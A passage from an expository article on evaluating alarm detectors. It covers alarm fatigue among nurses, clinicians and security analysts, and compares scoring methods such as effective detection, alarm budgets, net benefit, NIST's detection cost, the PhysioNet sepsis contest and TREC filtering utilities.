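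The nurses were more likely to respond to long alarms than to short ones, and they responded faster to unstable infants than to chronically ill ones. The number of alarms had no obvious effect across these ten infants. The infant with the most alarms (1,573) and the one with the fewest (75) both had response rates below the median.

### Reminders and drug alerts

Doctors also get alerts on screen, for instance when they prescribe two drugs that interact. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. An earlier review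 cited in the paper found that clinicians override 49 to 96% of drug safety alerts.

An override can be correct, because the clinician may know something that isn't in the record. Nobody reviewed the overrides in this study to see which were justified, so the study measures compliance with alerts, not the quality of the decisions.

A clinician's acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of visits a clinician handled made no detectable difference.

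These are correlations across clinicians, and overriding reminders may partly cause clinicians to receive more of them. A clinician who accepts a reminder for an overdue test will probably order the test, which stops the reminder. One who overrides it will see it again at the next visit. Clinicians who override often would then receive more reminders and more repeats, even if neither affected how they responded. The paper's figures on repeated reminders are also ambiguous. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of repeats if they had overridden the first reminder, and 51.9% if they had accepted it. Those who overrode again may have stopped reading the reminders, or they may have held to the same medical judgement.

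Ancker and colleagues also followed six newly introduced reminders to see whether acceptance declined over time. Only acceptance of the flu vaccination reminder peaked early and then fell, probably because patients who came late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. But in another study they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

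### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality, so hospitals have good reason to want early warnings even if they bring false alarms. The Epic Sepsis Model, one of the most widely used detectors, works inside a medical-record system and repeatedly updates each patient's risk.

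According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside evaluations of the sepsis model's first version reported areas under the ROC curve from 0.47 to 0.83. This area is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

Epic released a second version in November 2022, which is trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2026, tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found areas under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. Precision was still low and the alert burden high. The paper advises hospitals to test the model locally and to silence some of its alerts.

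Many evaluations of such models score each patient once, for example by the highest risk the model gave during the stay. This can hide repeated alarms and so overstate the precision that clinicians experience. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model flags 40 of them along with 95 of the other patients. Precision per patient is 30%. If each flagged patient with sepsis sets off two alerts before treatment starts, and each flagged patient without sepsis sets off six during a longer stay, the staff receive 650 alerts, of which 12% are true.

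### Security analysts

Companies often monitor their networks through a security operations centre, where analysts review alarms from many tools. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 people from seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms and two disagreed. Twelve agreed that most intrusion detectors produce an overwhelming number of alerts, and four disagreed. These answers are perceptions from a convenience sample recruited through managers, so they cannot establish how many alarms were false or how many went unanswered.

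The interviews better explain what analysts mean by "false positive". Most of the alarms they called this were *benign triggers*, which correctly match a rule but have a legitimate explanation. For instance, a tool may warn about a vulnerable version of Java that the company knowingly keeps for an old system. Like the correct but nonactionable alarms in the children's hospital, these would not be removed by more accurate detection, though information about the company might help remove them.

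Alahmadi and colleagues mention an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues in which analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. The disagreement may come partly from how analysts define a false alarm, since those who exclude benign triggers will count far fewer.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected 115 million network alerts from one centre over four years, or nearly 80,000 a day. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from a large operational environment where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a true attack. This is far below Axelsson's 2%.

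When analysts do look at an alarm, they may judge it reasonably well. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees real alarms from their own centre and asked whether each indicated a security problem. The employees answered correctly in 83% of cases but could rarely justify their answers correctly. The 83% is an accuracy, so if 83% of the alarms had been false, someone who dismissed them all would have done as well. The employees also knew that a researcher was waiting for an answer, unlike analysts facing a queue at the end of a shift.

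### Low precision, volume or repetition

Alarm fatigue could have three causes. People may learn that an alarm is rarely true, they may receive more alarms than they have time to answer, or they may stop noticing an alarm that keeps repeating. The right remedy depends on the cause. Extra staff would help when there are too many alarms to answer, but would not make anyone trust them. Blocking repeats would do little about false alarms that each concern a different patient.

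Observational studies have trouble separating these causes because the causes usually occur together. On the ward that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, 99% of the alarms for clinical conditions were nonactionable, so a count of nonactionable alarms was almost the same as a count of all alarms. Lowering a detector's firing threshold adds alarms and usually lowers precision too. A patient with many alarms often has the same alarm repeatedly.

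An experiment can separate the effects of precision, volume and repetition. Suppose nurses in a simulated ward receive 30 alarms, three of them real. Making 15 of the 30 real would raise precision while keeping the volume fixed. Giving the nurses 60 alarms, six of them real, would double the volume at the original precision. To test repetition, the 30 alarms could concern five patients instead of 30, with repeats just as likely to be real as first alarms. Otherwise, people might ignore repeats because they are less often true.

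*Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* describes a simulation in which each nurse received 30 alarms, three of them important, both with and without a wearable aid for sorting them. With the aid, the median improvement in response to the important alarms was 118%. Making it easier to tell which alarms matter can therefore improve response a great deal, even when alarm volume and precision stay the same. But one alarm in ten was important in the simulation, a much higher proportion than the one in a hundred on a real ward.

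Some evidence suggests that the number of alarms alone can make people less responsive. In a trial of public health messages that Ancker and colleagues cite, the odds that recipients remembered a message's content fell by 41% for each extra message per week. The messages were not false alarms, so mistrust is an unlikely explanation. But remembering a message is quite different from responding to a bedside alarm.

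Other studies found that the number of alarms had little or no effect on how people responded. The review of drug alerts and a later study of drug interaction alerts both found no correlation between the number of alerts and the share overridden. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that a hospital project cut alarms from 4.5 to 1.3 per patient per hour, but response times did not improve. This is evidence against expecting fewer alarms to fix the problem by themselves. However, the observers watched for 20 minutes at a time, and at the new rate a single patient would average fewer than one alarm in that period. The staff may also have needed longer than four months to regain trust in the alarms.

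Studies of this kind should compare responses to the same types of alarm before and after a change. Ancker and colleagues mention a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The drop may reflect a recovery from fatigue, but it could also have happened without any change in the pharmacists' behaviour. Out of every 100 alerts, they would originally have overridden 93. If the hospital had removed 50 that they always overrode, they would still have overridden 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%.

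The evidence on repetition is mixed as well. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who received more repeated alerts were less likely to accept them. In the later study at the children's hospital, nurses who had already responded to an alarm from a patient responded faster to that patient's next one. Nurses with less than a year of experience were also faster than their colleagues, which would fit with nurses learning over time that most alarms are unimportant. Response times rose a little with each hour of a shift, but that could be ordinary tiredness.

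Questionnaires are of limited use for measuring alarm fatigue. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses in Germany, found no significant difference in reported fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. In hospital interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some people said useless alerts caused them less fatigue because they no longer relied on the alerts. Somebody who ignores every alarm might therefore report less fatigue on a questionnaire than somebody who struggles to answer them all. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue, and that evidence is lacking on how strongly it is linked to alarm load.

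People seem to leave many alarms unanswered when most are useless. It is still unclear how much of this comes from low precision, from volume or from repetition. Ancker and colleagues come closest to separating these causes. They measured visits, alerts per visit and repeated alerts separately, but did not directly measure how many alerts were correct.

### Effective detection

In 2013, malware-detection software at the retailer Target detected an intrusion and raised an alarm. Alahmadi and colleagues report that a team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to the security centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. The alarm counts as a hit for the software, but the attackers still stole customers' card data.

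A score can allow for this by multiplying recall by the share of true alarms that people answer:

effective detection = recall × answered share

Suppose one detector has a recall of 0.9 but raises so many false alarms that people answer only 40% of its true ones. Its effective detection is 0.36. A second detector has a recall of 0.6, but people answer 80% of its true alarms, so its effective detection is 0.48. The second misses four times as many events, yet people still respond to more events when they use it. The first would do better only if people answered more than 53% of its true alarms.

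The answered share in the formula must be the share of true alarms that staff answer, but studies often report the share of all alarms answered. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, for example, defines an "uninvestigated rate" as the share of all alerts that nobody reaches a decision on. If staff choose at random which alarms to answer, the two shares are the same. If they choose as well as the nurses in Philadelphia seem to have done, they might answer 40% of all alarms but 90% of the true ones, and the first detector's effective detection would be 0.81.

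The share of alarms answered also depends on the deadline for a response. In the busiest group on the ward in Bonafide and colleagues' study, nurses had reached half of the alarms after 8.3 minutes and three quarters after 57.6 minutes. An evaluator therefore has to decide how late a response can come and still count. Training can also change the share. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterwards.

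A detector that never fires has an effective detection of zero. The measure penalizes constant firing less reliably, because false alarms lower it only if they make people less likely to respond. If a team answered every alarm, effective detection would equal recall, and a detector that always fires would get a perfect score while wasting most of the team's time. Evaluators should therefore also report the number of alarms per real event.

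The table shows how much the response can matter, using the invented stream of 100,000 cases from the earlier comparison of firing thresholds. It makes two simple assumptions about staff. Under the first, they can answer 1,000 alarms and take them in random order. Under the second, they answer each alarm with a probability equal to the detector's precision. Psychologists call this probability matching, and Ancker and colleagues suggest it as one explanation for how people respond to alerts.

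| Fires on cases at | Alarms | Recall | Youden's J | Effective detection, 1,000 answered | Effective detection, probability matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 0.32 | 0.319 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 30% and above | 1,400 | 0.62 | 0.612 | **0.44** | **0.27** |
| 5% and above | 5,400 | 0.82 | 0.774 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 1.5% and above | 13,400 | 0.94 | **0.814** | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Every level | 100,000 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

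At the threshold that gives the highest J, people respond to only about 7% of real events under either assumption. Firing only on cases at 30% and above, which is also the best threshold for F1, does several times better. The agreement with F1 is expected under probability matching, where effective detection is recall times precision. When events are rare, the Matthews correlation is close to the square root of that product, so it ranks detectors in nearly the same order. If people match their responses to precision, that is a good reason to use F1 or the Matthews correlation instead of J.

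### Alarm budgets

An *alarm budget* is the largest number of alarms that staff should receive in a given period, such as a patient-day on a ward or an analyst's shift. The evaluator estimates it from the time staff have available. For example, an analyst who has six hours for alarms and needs ten minutes for each can handle 36 in a shift. The evaluator then scores each detector by its recall within the budget. A detector that never fires scores zero, as it does under a limit on the false-alarm rate.

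A budget of K alarms for N cases with base rate p limits the false-alarm rate to

(K / N − p × recall) / (1 − p)

because the hits use up part of the budget. At Axelsson's imaginary installation, with 100,000 events a day and a recall of 0.7, one shift of 36 alarms allows a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 2,900. At that rate only 3.9% of the alarms are true. The officer would have time to answer all of them but might not believe them, so a budget based on time alone is not enough if low precision is what discourages people. A minimum precision could be added as a second condition.

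At the hospital count of 187 audible alarms per patient-day, a nurse with two patients would hear 187 alarms in a 12-hour shift, and spending one minute on each would take more than three hours. At the rate of 1.3 alarms per patient per hour achieved by the alarm-reduction project, the same nurse would hear about 31.

Ancker and colleagues' figures give a rough guess at how many reminders to show per visit. If each extra reminder caused the acceptance rate of all reminders to fall by 30%, two reminders per visit would lead to 1.4 times as many acceptances as one, three to 1.47 times as many, and four to only 1.37 times. Beyond three, each added reminder would reduce total acceptances. The median clinician received 3.2. Because the 30% may not be a causal effect, the estimate supports running a trial but not adopting a limit of three.

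Alarms are spread unevenly, so a unit can meet its average alarm budget while one nurse is overwhelmed. In Bonafide and colleagues' study, the median filming session contained 75 alarms, but one child set off 1,430 in five hours. A limit per patient, or a pause before the same alarm can sound again, deals with such cases directly. Short delays can also remove many alarms. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have suppressed nearly all of these, but it would also have delayed every alarm for an infant in real trouble.

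Staff can make better use of a budget if the detector ranks its alarms. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, propose that security analysts start with the highest-risk alert and work down the list until their time runs out. In the invented stream, a team that can answer 1,000 alarms would take the 400 cases at 80% first and then 600 of those at 30%. It would reach 500 of the 1,000 real events, compared with 443 if it picked alarms from the same two groups at random. Lowering the threshold further would do no harm, because the extra alarms would sit at the bottom of the list. Ranking only works for alarms that can wait, and a nurse cannot hold back a cardiac alarm to see whether a more urgent one arrives later.

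Uetz and colleagues tested rankings on eight sets of security alerts. The ranking that combined five signs of risk had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for sorting by each alert's assigned severity level. The signs include many alerts on one machine in a short time, several different kinds of alert together, and rare kinds of alert. A burst of alerts raises the risk score, but a frequently repeated kind of alert lowers it, so blocking all repeats could hide an attack.

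The area under the curve can overstate how useful a ranking is to a team that can check only a few alerts, because it also rewards the correct ordering of alerts that nobody will ever reach. In one company network that Uetz and colleagues studied, a single tool raised 15,060 alerts in a week. Three shifts a day, checking 36 alerts each, would get through 756, or 5% of them. The ranking's value to that team depends on how many true alerts are in the top 5%, and two rankings with the same area can differ greatly there.

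Bundling alerts also makes a budget easy to meet on paper. Some security products combine several alerts about one user or machine into a single notice. Uetz and colleagues decided against ranking users or machines by a combined score, because an analyst would still have to examine the alerts behind it. Their model assumes every alert takes the same time to review, which they admit may be too simple. Counting review minutes instead of alarms would deal with both problems, but someone would first have to measure how long the reviews take.

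## Scores that compare a detector with doing nothing

An alarm budget limits the work a detector creates but does not show whether the detector is worth that work. Someone has to judge how much a catch is worth and how much harm a false alarm does. With those two figures, an evaluator can score a detector by how much better or worse off its users are with it than without it.

### The value of a detector

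Let B be the benefit of catching an event instead of missing it, and C the cost of a false alarm, both in the same unit, such as money or hours of work. With base rate p, a detector's expected value per case is

value = p × recall × B − (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × C

Let p be the probability of an event, B the benefit of catching it, and C the harm of a false alarm. A detector that never fires has a value of zero because it catches no events and raises no false alarms. A perfect detector is worth pB. One that always fires is worth pB − (1 − p)C, which is far below zero when events are rare and the benefit of a catch offsets only a few false alarms.

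On a case with probability s of being an event, firing gains sB and loses (1 − s)C on average. It therefore pays when

s > C / (B + C)

If a catch is worth nine false alarms, the threshold is 10%. Unlike the best thresholds for J and F1, it stays the same if events become rarer or the detector improves.

A detector as a whole is better than never firing only if its precision is above the same fraction, C / (B + C). When a catch gains exactly as much as a false alarm loses, precision has to exceed one half, which is also the condition for having higher accuracy than a detector that never fires.

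J uses a different ratio of B to C. Setting B = 1/p and C = 1/(1 − p) turns the formula into recall minus the false-alarm rate, which is J. One catch then counts as much as (1 − p)/p false alarms. These weights exactly offset the base rate, so always firing scores the same as never firing.

Neither B nor C is easy to measure. The benefit depends on what would have happened without the alarm. If nurses would have noticed half of the deteriorating patients in time anyway, a catch is worth about half as much on average. The formula also counts every false alarm as equally harmful, but if alarms make people slower to answer later ones, the hundredth false alarm of a shift does more harm than the first.

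### Net benefit and decision curves

Only the ratio of B to C matters for comparing detectors. People who cannot assign a value to a catch may still be able to say how many false alarms they would accept for one. Medical researchers often ask for this ratio as a *threshold probability*, t, the lowest chance of disease at which a doctor would act. A doctor whose threshold is 10% treats one catch as worth nine false alarms.

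Dividing the value by B and replacing C/B with t / (1 − t) gives the *net benefit*:

net benefit = hits / N − (false alarms / N) × t / (1 − t)

where N is the number of cases. A net benefit of 0.005 is worth as much as five hits per 1,000 cases with no false alarms.

*Decision-curve analysis* plots net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities t, because doctors and patients disagree about the right one. The plot also includes two strategies that need no detector. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero, and treating everybody has a negative net benefit when t exceeds the base rate. When t equals the base rate, a detector's net benefit is the base rate times J.

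In a decision curve for a model that outputs probabilities, t is usually also the firing threshold. The table below treats the two separately to show what happens when users with different preferences use a detector whose threshold someone else set. It uses the invented stream of 100,000 cases, 1,000 of them events. Each entry is the net benefit for the whole stream, measured in hits, and the best value in each column is in bold.

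| Fires on cases at | A hit is worth 1 false alarm | 4 false alarms | 9 false alarms | 49 false alarms | 99 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No level | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | **240** | 300 | 311 | 318 | 319 |
| 30% and above | −160 | **425** | **533** | 604 | 612 |
| 5% and above | −3,760 | −325 | 311 | **727** | 774 |
| 1.5% and above | −11,520 | −2,175 | −444 | 686 | **814** |
| Every level | −98,000 | −23,750 | −10,000 | −1,020 | 0 |

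The 1.5% threshold, which has the highest J, is worse than never firing for anyone who would accept fewer than about 13 false alarms per hit. But in every column, the same detector has a positive value at some other threshold. A negative value may therefore mean that the threshold is wrong for these users, even if the detector is good.

### NIST's detection cost

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested speaker recognition since 1996. In these tests, a system gets a recording of a known person and has to detect whether that person speaks in another recording. NIST (2024) sets out the score in the plan for its 2024 evaluation, starting from an expected cost:

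cost = miss cost × p × miss rate + false-alarm cost × (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

Here p is the assumed share of recordings in which the target person speaks. NIST then divides this cost by the lowest cost that a system could achieve without processing the recordings, by either always accepting or always rejecting them. When always rejecting is cheaper, the result simplifies to

normalised cost = miss rate + β × false-alarm rate

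where

β = (false-alarm cost / miss cost) × (1 − p) / p

A perfect system has a normalised cost of 0, and a system that never fires has a normalised cost of 1. If the normalised cost is above 1, using the system is worse than leaving it off. One minus the normalised cost is the system's value as a fraction of a perfect system's value. This fraction equals J when β = 1.

Suppose a miss costs 10, a false alarm costs 1, and the target rate is 0.01, so that β is 9.9. A detector with a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 has a J of 0.8, but its normalised cost is 0.1 + 9.9 × 0.1, or 1.09. In 100,000 recordings, 1,000 would contain the target. A silent system would miss them all, at a cost of 10,000. The detector would miss 100, at a cost of 1,000, and raise 9,900 false alarms, for a total cost of 10,900. At the same recall, its false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.091 for it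 to cost less than the silent system.

The 2024 plan is stricter than this example. It gives misses and false alarms equal costs and averages the normalised cost over target rates of 0.01 and 0.005, for which β is 99 and 199. The detector with a J of 0.8 would have a normalised cost of 10 at the first rate and 20 at the second, giving a score of 15. *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Singer, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes that evaluation as the latest in the series.

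When misses and false alarms have equal costs, the cost before normalisation is the error rate at the assumed target rate. NIST's score therefore ranks systems at each target rate as accuracy would if targets were that rare. Normalisation meets the credit demand, because a published cost of 1 marks a useless system, but silence still scores better than many systems that carry information. Random firing scores worse than silence. At a target rate of 0.01, a coin flip has a normalised cost of 50.

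The target rate in the formula need not match the share of targets in the test. NIST can include enough target recordings to measure recall well and still score systems as if targets were rare, which F1 does not allow. But changing the assumed rate changes the score. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2022) used rates of 0.01 and 0.05, while the 2016 and 2024 evaluations used 0.01 and 0.005. A detector with a fixed threshold, a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would score 0.495 with the 2021 rates and 0.945 with the 2024 rates. Someone comparing the two years could easily mistake the change in rates for a worse detector.

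NIST also sets the firing threshold. Each system reports a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the recording is if the target speaks in it than if the target does not. The system counts as firing when this number exceeds the logarithm of β, which is the best threshold if the ratios are accurate. NIST separately calculates a minimum cost, using the threshold that works best on the test data. The minimum never exceeds 1, since a high enough threshold stops any system from firing, but the actual cost, at NIST's threshold, can. A system with a minimum of 0.4 and an actual cost of 1.2 separates speakers usefully but reports misleading ratios.

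### The PhysioNet sepsis contest

The benefit of a catch often depends on when the alarm comes. In 2019, the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, an annual contest in analysing medical data, used a score that took this into account. That year, 104 teams submitted algorithms for predicting sepsis in intensive care, and each algorithm had to output a yes or a no for every hour of a patient's stay.

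Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020) describe the scoring in the journal version of their paper on the contest. For a patient who develops sepsis, a yes earns points from 12 hours before onset until 3 hours after, with the most at 6 hours before. A yes more than 12 hours before onset loses a little. A no loses points from 6 hours before onset, and the penalty grows over time. For a patient who never develops sepsis, each yes loses a little and each no scores zero.

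The organisers added up the points over all hours and patients, then rescaled the total:

score = (total − total of silence) / (best possible total − total of silence)

An algorithm that never fires has a negative total because it misses every patient with sepsis. Subtracting that total and rescaling puts silence at 0 and the best possible algorithm at 1. Compared with silence, an alarm therefore gains the reward for predicting sepsis plus the penalty it avoids for predicting none. As the onset approaches, the reward shrinks but the avoided penalty grows, so a late alarm is not necessarily worth less in its own hour than an early one. Starting early helps because the algorithm collects points for more hours.

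Scoring each hour also exposes repeated false alarms, which scoring each patient once can hide. If 0.05 points were deducted for each hourly false alarm, an algorithm that flagged a patient without sepsis every hour for two days would lose 2.4 points. However, an algorithm also keeps earning points for each hour it repeats a correct alarm, even though staff may already have answered it.

Teams could train on 40,336 patient records from two hospital systems, A and B. The hidden test data came from those two and from a third, C, for which the teams had no records at all. Reyna, Josef and colleagues, in *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data*, give the scores of the five top-ranked teams:

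| Team | Overall | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morrill and others | 0.360 | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 |
| Du and others | 0.345 | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 |
| Zabihi and others | 0.339 | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 |
| Li and others | 0.337 | 0.420 | 0.401 | −0.156 |
| Singh and others | 0.337 | 0.401 | 0.407 | −0.094 |

At hospital C, all five did worse than an algorithm that never fires. The best unofficial entry did too, scoring −0.048 there and 0.364 overall. This is hard to see in the overall score because hospital C contributed only about 13% of the weight, judging from how the columns combine. If each hospital had counted equally, the winner's score would have been 0.248.

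The area under the ROC curve did not reveal the problem. The algorithms ranked almost the same by this measure at hospitals A and C (rank correlation 0.938), but their rankings by the contest's score at the two hospitals were unrelated (−0.033). Within hospital C, the two measures were also almost uncorrelated (0.054).

The scores probably fell below zero at hospital C because the firing thresholds did not transfer. The area under the curve does not depend on a threshold, so it can stay high when an algorithm ranks patients well but fires far too often. If so, a few weeks of local data might have been enough to raise the thresholds and bring the scores back to zero or above. But a rank correlation shows only that the algorithms kept their order, which they could have done even if they had all become worse at recognising sepsis there.

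The result also depends on the point values, which Reyna and colleagues chose to reflect broad clinical realities. They say a hospital could substitute its own. With a smaller penalty for false alarms, some of the negative scores might have been positive.

Zero on this scale represents a hospital where staff already look for sepsis without an algorithm. Patients counted as septic only if clinicians had taken blood cultures and given antibiotics, so staff had suspected an infection in all of them. An algorithm could help by alerting staff to these patients sooner, but the five algorithms at hospital C produced so many false or badly timed alarms that this help did not outweigh the harm under the contest's scoring.

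### Document filtering at TREC

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of tests of search technology, ran a filtering track in which systems received a stream of news articles and had to accept or reject each one as it arrived, based on its relevance to a user's topic. Accepting an irrelevant article is a false alarm, and a system that accepts nothing is a silent detector.

In the 2002 track, a relevant article earned 2 points and an irrelevant one lost 1, so accepting an article paid if its chance of being relevant was above one third. Silence earned zero. Robertson and Soboroff, in *The TREC 2002 Filtering Track Report*, explain why the organisers did not simply average these points over topics. A topic with many accepted articles would dominate the average, and one disastrous topic could outweigh any number of good ones. They therefore divided the points for each topic by the highest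 possible total, which is twice the number of relevant articles, and cut off any result below −0.5. They then rescaled the range from −0.5 to 1 so that it ran from 0 to 1:

scaled utility = (max(points / highest possible total, −0.5) + 0.5) / 1.5

A system that accepts nothing gets zero points on every topic, so its scaled utility is 0.5 / 1.5, or one third. This credit is unearned, and its size depends only on the cut-off. The same system would score one half with the cut-off at −1 and three quarters with it at −3.

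The cut-off can also change whether a system ranks above silence. Suppose two topics have 20 relevant articles each. On one, a system accepts 18 relevant and 6 irrelevant articles and earns 30 points. On the other, it accepts 100 irrelevant articles and loses 100 points. Its scaled utilities are 0.83 and 0, which average 0.42. Silence scores one third, so the system ranks above it despite losing 70 points overall.

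Hull and Robertson, in *The TREC-8 Filtering Track Final Report*, justify such a limit by saying that a user who gets too many irrelevant articles will eventually delete the topic. That is reasonable, because articles nobody reads do no further harm, but it does not require giving a system that never fires a score other than zero. Hull and Robertson mention a version with separate values for the zero point and the lower limit, which would have allowed negative scores, and say they used a single value for simplicity.

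The 2002 track also used a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

F = 1.25 × relevant accepted / (all accepted + 0.25 × all relevant)

The organisers set F to zero for a system that accepted nothing. On a topic with 20 relevant articles, a system that accepts one relevant and nine irrelevant articles has a higher F (0.08) than a system that accepts nothing, but a lower scaled utility (0.22). TREC's *Filtering Track* lists another measure, from an earlier year, that also gives zero to a system that accepts nothing. It divides the number of relevant articles accepted by either the number accepted or a fixed minimum, whichever is larger. If the minimum is 50, a system that accepts a single relevant article scores 0.02 instead of a perfect precision of 1.

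#### How far systems fell below silence

The clearest figures come from TREC-8, held in 1999, where systems filtered about 210,000 *Financial Times* articles for 50 topics. In the adaptive task, a system began with only a description of the topic and learned whether an article was relevant only after accepting it. On the stricter of two point schemes, a relevant article earned 3 points and an irrelevant one lost 2, so precision had to exceed 40%. Over the whole period, no adaptive system did better than accepting nothing. These were the five best groups' runs:

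| Group | Scaled utility minus that of silence | Articles accepted per topic | Precision | Relevant articles found | Topics with a positive total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Iowa | −0.012 | 3.5 | 32% | 57 | 10 |
| TNO and Twente | −0.015 | 5.7 | 36% | 102 | 11 |
| CLARITECH | −0.025 | 10.0 | 36% | 180 | 11 |
| University of Massachusetts | −0.071 | 17.4 | 31% | 266 | 12 |
| Microsoft | −0.153 | 23.3 | 25% | 295 | 14 |

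Before scaling, these figures are losses of about 1.3 points per topic for Iowa and 17 for Microsoft. Microsoft's run had a positive total on only 14 of the 50 topics, the most of any run in the table.

In the table, groups that accepted fewer articles generally scored higher. The runs from TNO and CLARITECH found more relevant articles than Iowa's and had higher precision, yet they scored lower. Hull and Robertson prove that with fixed points per article, this can happen only when both totals are negative. With 3 points for a relevant article and −2 for an irrelevant one, a system that accepts 36 relevant and 64 irrelevant articles loses 20 points, while one that accepts 3 relevant and 7 irrelevant articles loses only 5. At either precision, accepting articles loses points on average, so the system that accepts fewer scores higher.

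The more lenient scheme deducted only 1 point for an irrelevant article, so a system needed precision above 25% to beat silence. Five adaptive systems consistently did, the best by 0.034. In batch filtering, where systems had a large set of judged articles to learn from, almost all beat silence on both schemes.

The adaptive systems also improved over time. On the stricter scheme, all of them scored below silence in 1992, but six runs scored above it by 1993, and some still did in 1994. A system that accepts nothing avoids the early losses but never learns which articles are relevant. Comparing totals over a short trial can therefore make silence look better even when the system would be more useful in the long run.

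Robertson and Soboroff reported that by 2002 most adaptive systems outperformed the system that retrieved nothing. Better methods probably explain some of this, but the task had also become easier. Systems now received three relevant articles per topic at the start, and precision had to exceed only 33%. After seeing the TREC-8 results, Hull and Robertson had proposed giving systems one or two such examples.

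### Should silence ever win?

The results at TREC and hospital C violate the ranking demand that silence should never outrank an informative detector. One response is to reject the score. Hull and Robertson report an argument from the filtering researchers' mailing list that a utility score may measure a particular user's preferences more than the quality of a system. They also note that a system with a negative total could score better by adding a random element. For example, discarding half its accepted articles at random would halve its expected loss without making it any better at recognising relevant ones.

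This view also has a practical argument behind it. Hull and Robertson complain that the TREC tasks favoured highly conservative strategies, which left systems little opportunity to learn. A developer whose early attempts all score below zero can raise the score fastest by making the detector fire less. Under J, the developer's score would rise as the detector got better at telling events from clean inputs, long before it was good enough to use.

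The opposing view is that false alarms do real harm, and that a score has to ignore this harm to always rank an informative detector above silence. A barely informative detector fires on only a slightly larger share of events than of clean inputs. If a score gives fixed points to each outcome, every such detector can score above silence only if one catch counts for at least (1 − p)/p false alarms, where p is the share of inputs that are events. At Axelsson's base rate of 2 intrusions per 100,000 inputs, that is 49,999 false alarms for one intrusion, so requiring this of a fixed-point score is not neutral about the harm false alarms do.

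The opposing view is more convincing for deciding whether to switch on a particular detector. If a hospital has good reason to think that a catch is worth ten false alarms, and the detector will raise thirty false alarms for each catch, the detector's J is no reason to install it. Hull and Robertson concede that the behaviour they find awkward reflects a real user preference, provided the utility function describes that preference well.

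If misses and false alarms are weighted wrongly, a detector that never fires can outscore a useful one, as happened when people judged Finley's tornado forecasts by accuracy, which counts both errors equally. Evaluators should therefore ask the people affected by these errors how many false alarms a catch is worth, fix that number before the test, and also show the results for other plausible numbers. A detector that scores below never firing only when a catch is worth fewer than two false alarms is useful over a wider range of values than one that does so whenever a catch is worth fewer than fifty.

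Evaluators should also check whether another threshold would help. The scores at hospital C do not show whether the algorithms would be useless at any threshold or fired too readily at the one used. NIST's minimum cost distinguishes these cases. If it is well below 1 while the actual cost is above 1, the remedy is to adjust the threshold or the calibration. If the minimum is 1, no threshold makes the detector better than never firing at those costs. Even then, a detector with a positive J may be worth developing further, or using where events are more common.

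## Scoring detectors that may decline to answer

The scores described so far assume that a detector gives a verdict on every case. Many detectors can *abstain*, by reporting "not sure" or by skipping a case, for instance because a file is too large to scan. An abstention gives no verdict, unlike silence, which counts as a verdict of "no event". The case may then go to a person or a second test, or it may get no further review.

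### Coverage and selective recall

*Coverage* is the share of cases on which the detector gives a verdict. *Selective recall* is recall on the real events among those cases. Suppose a test contains 100 real events, and a detector skips 60 of them and catches 38 of the other 40. Its selective recall is 95%, although it caught only 38% of all the real events.

The two figures are linked by the detector's coverage of real events:

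recall = coverage of real events × selective recall

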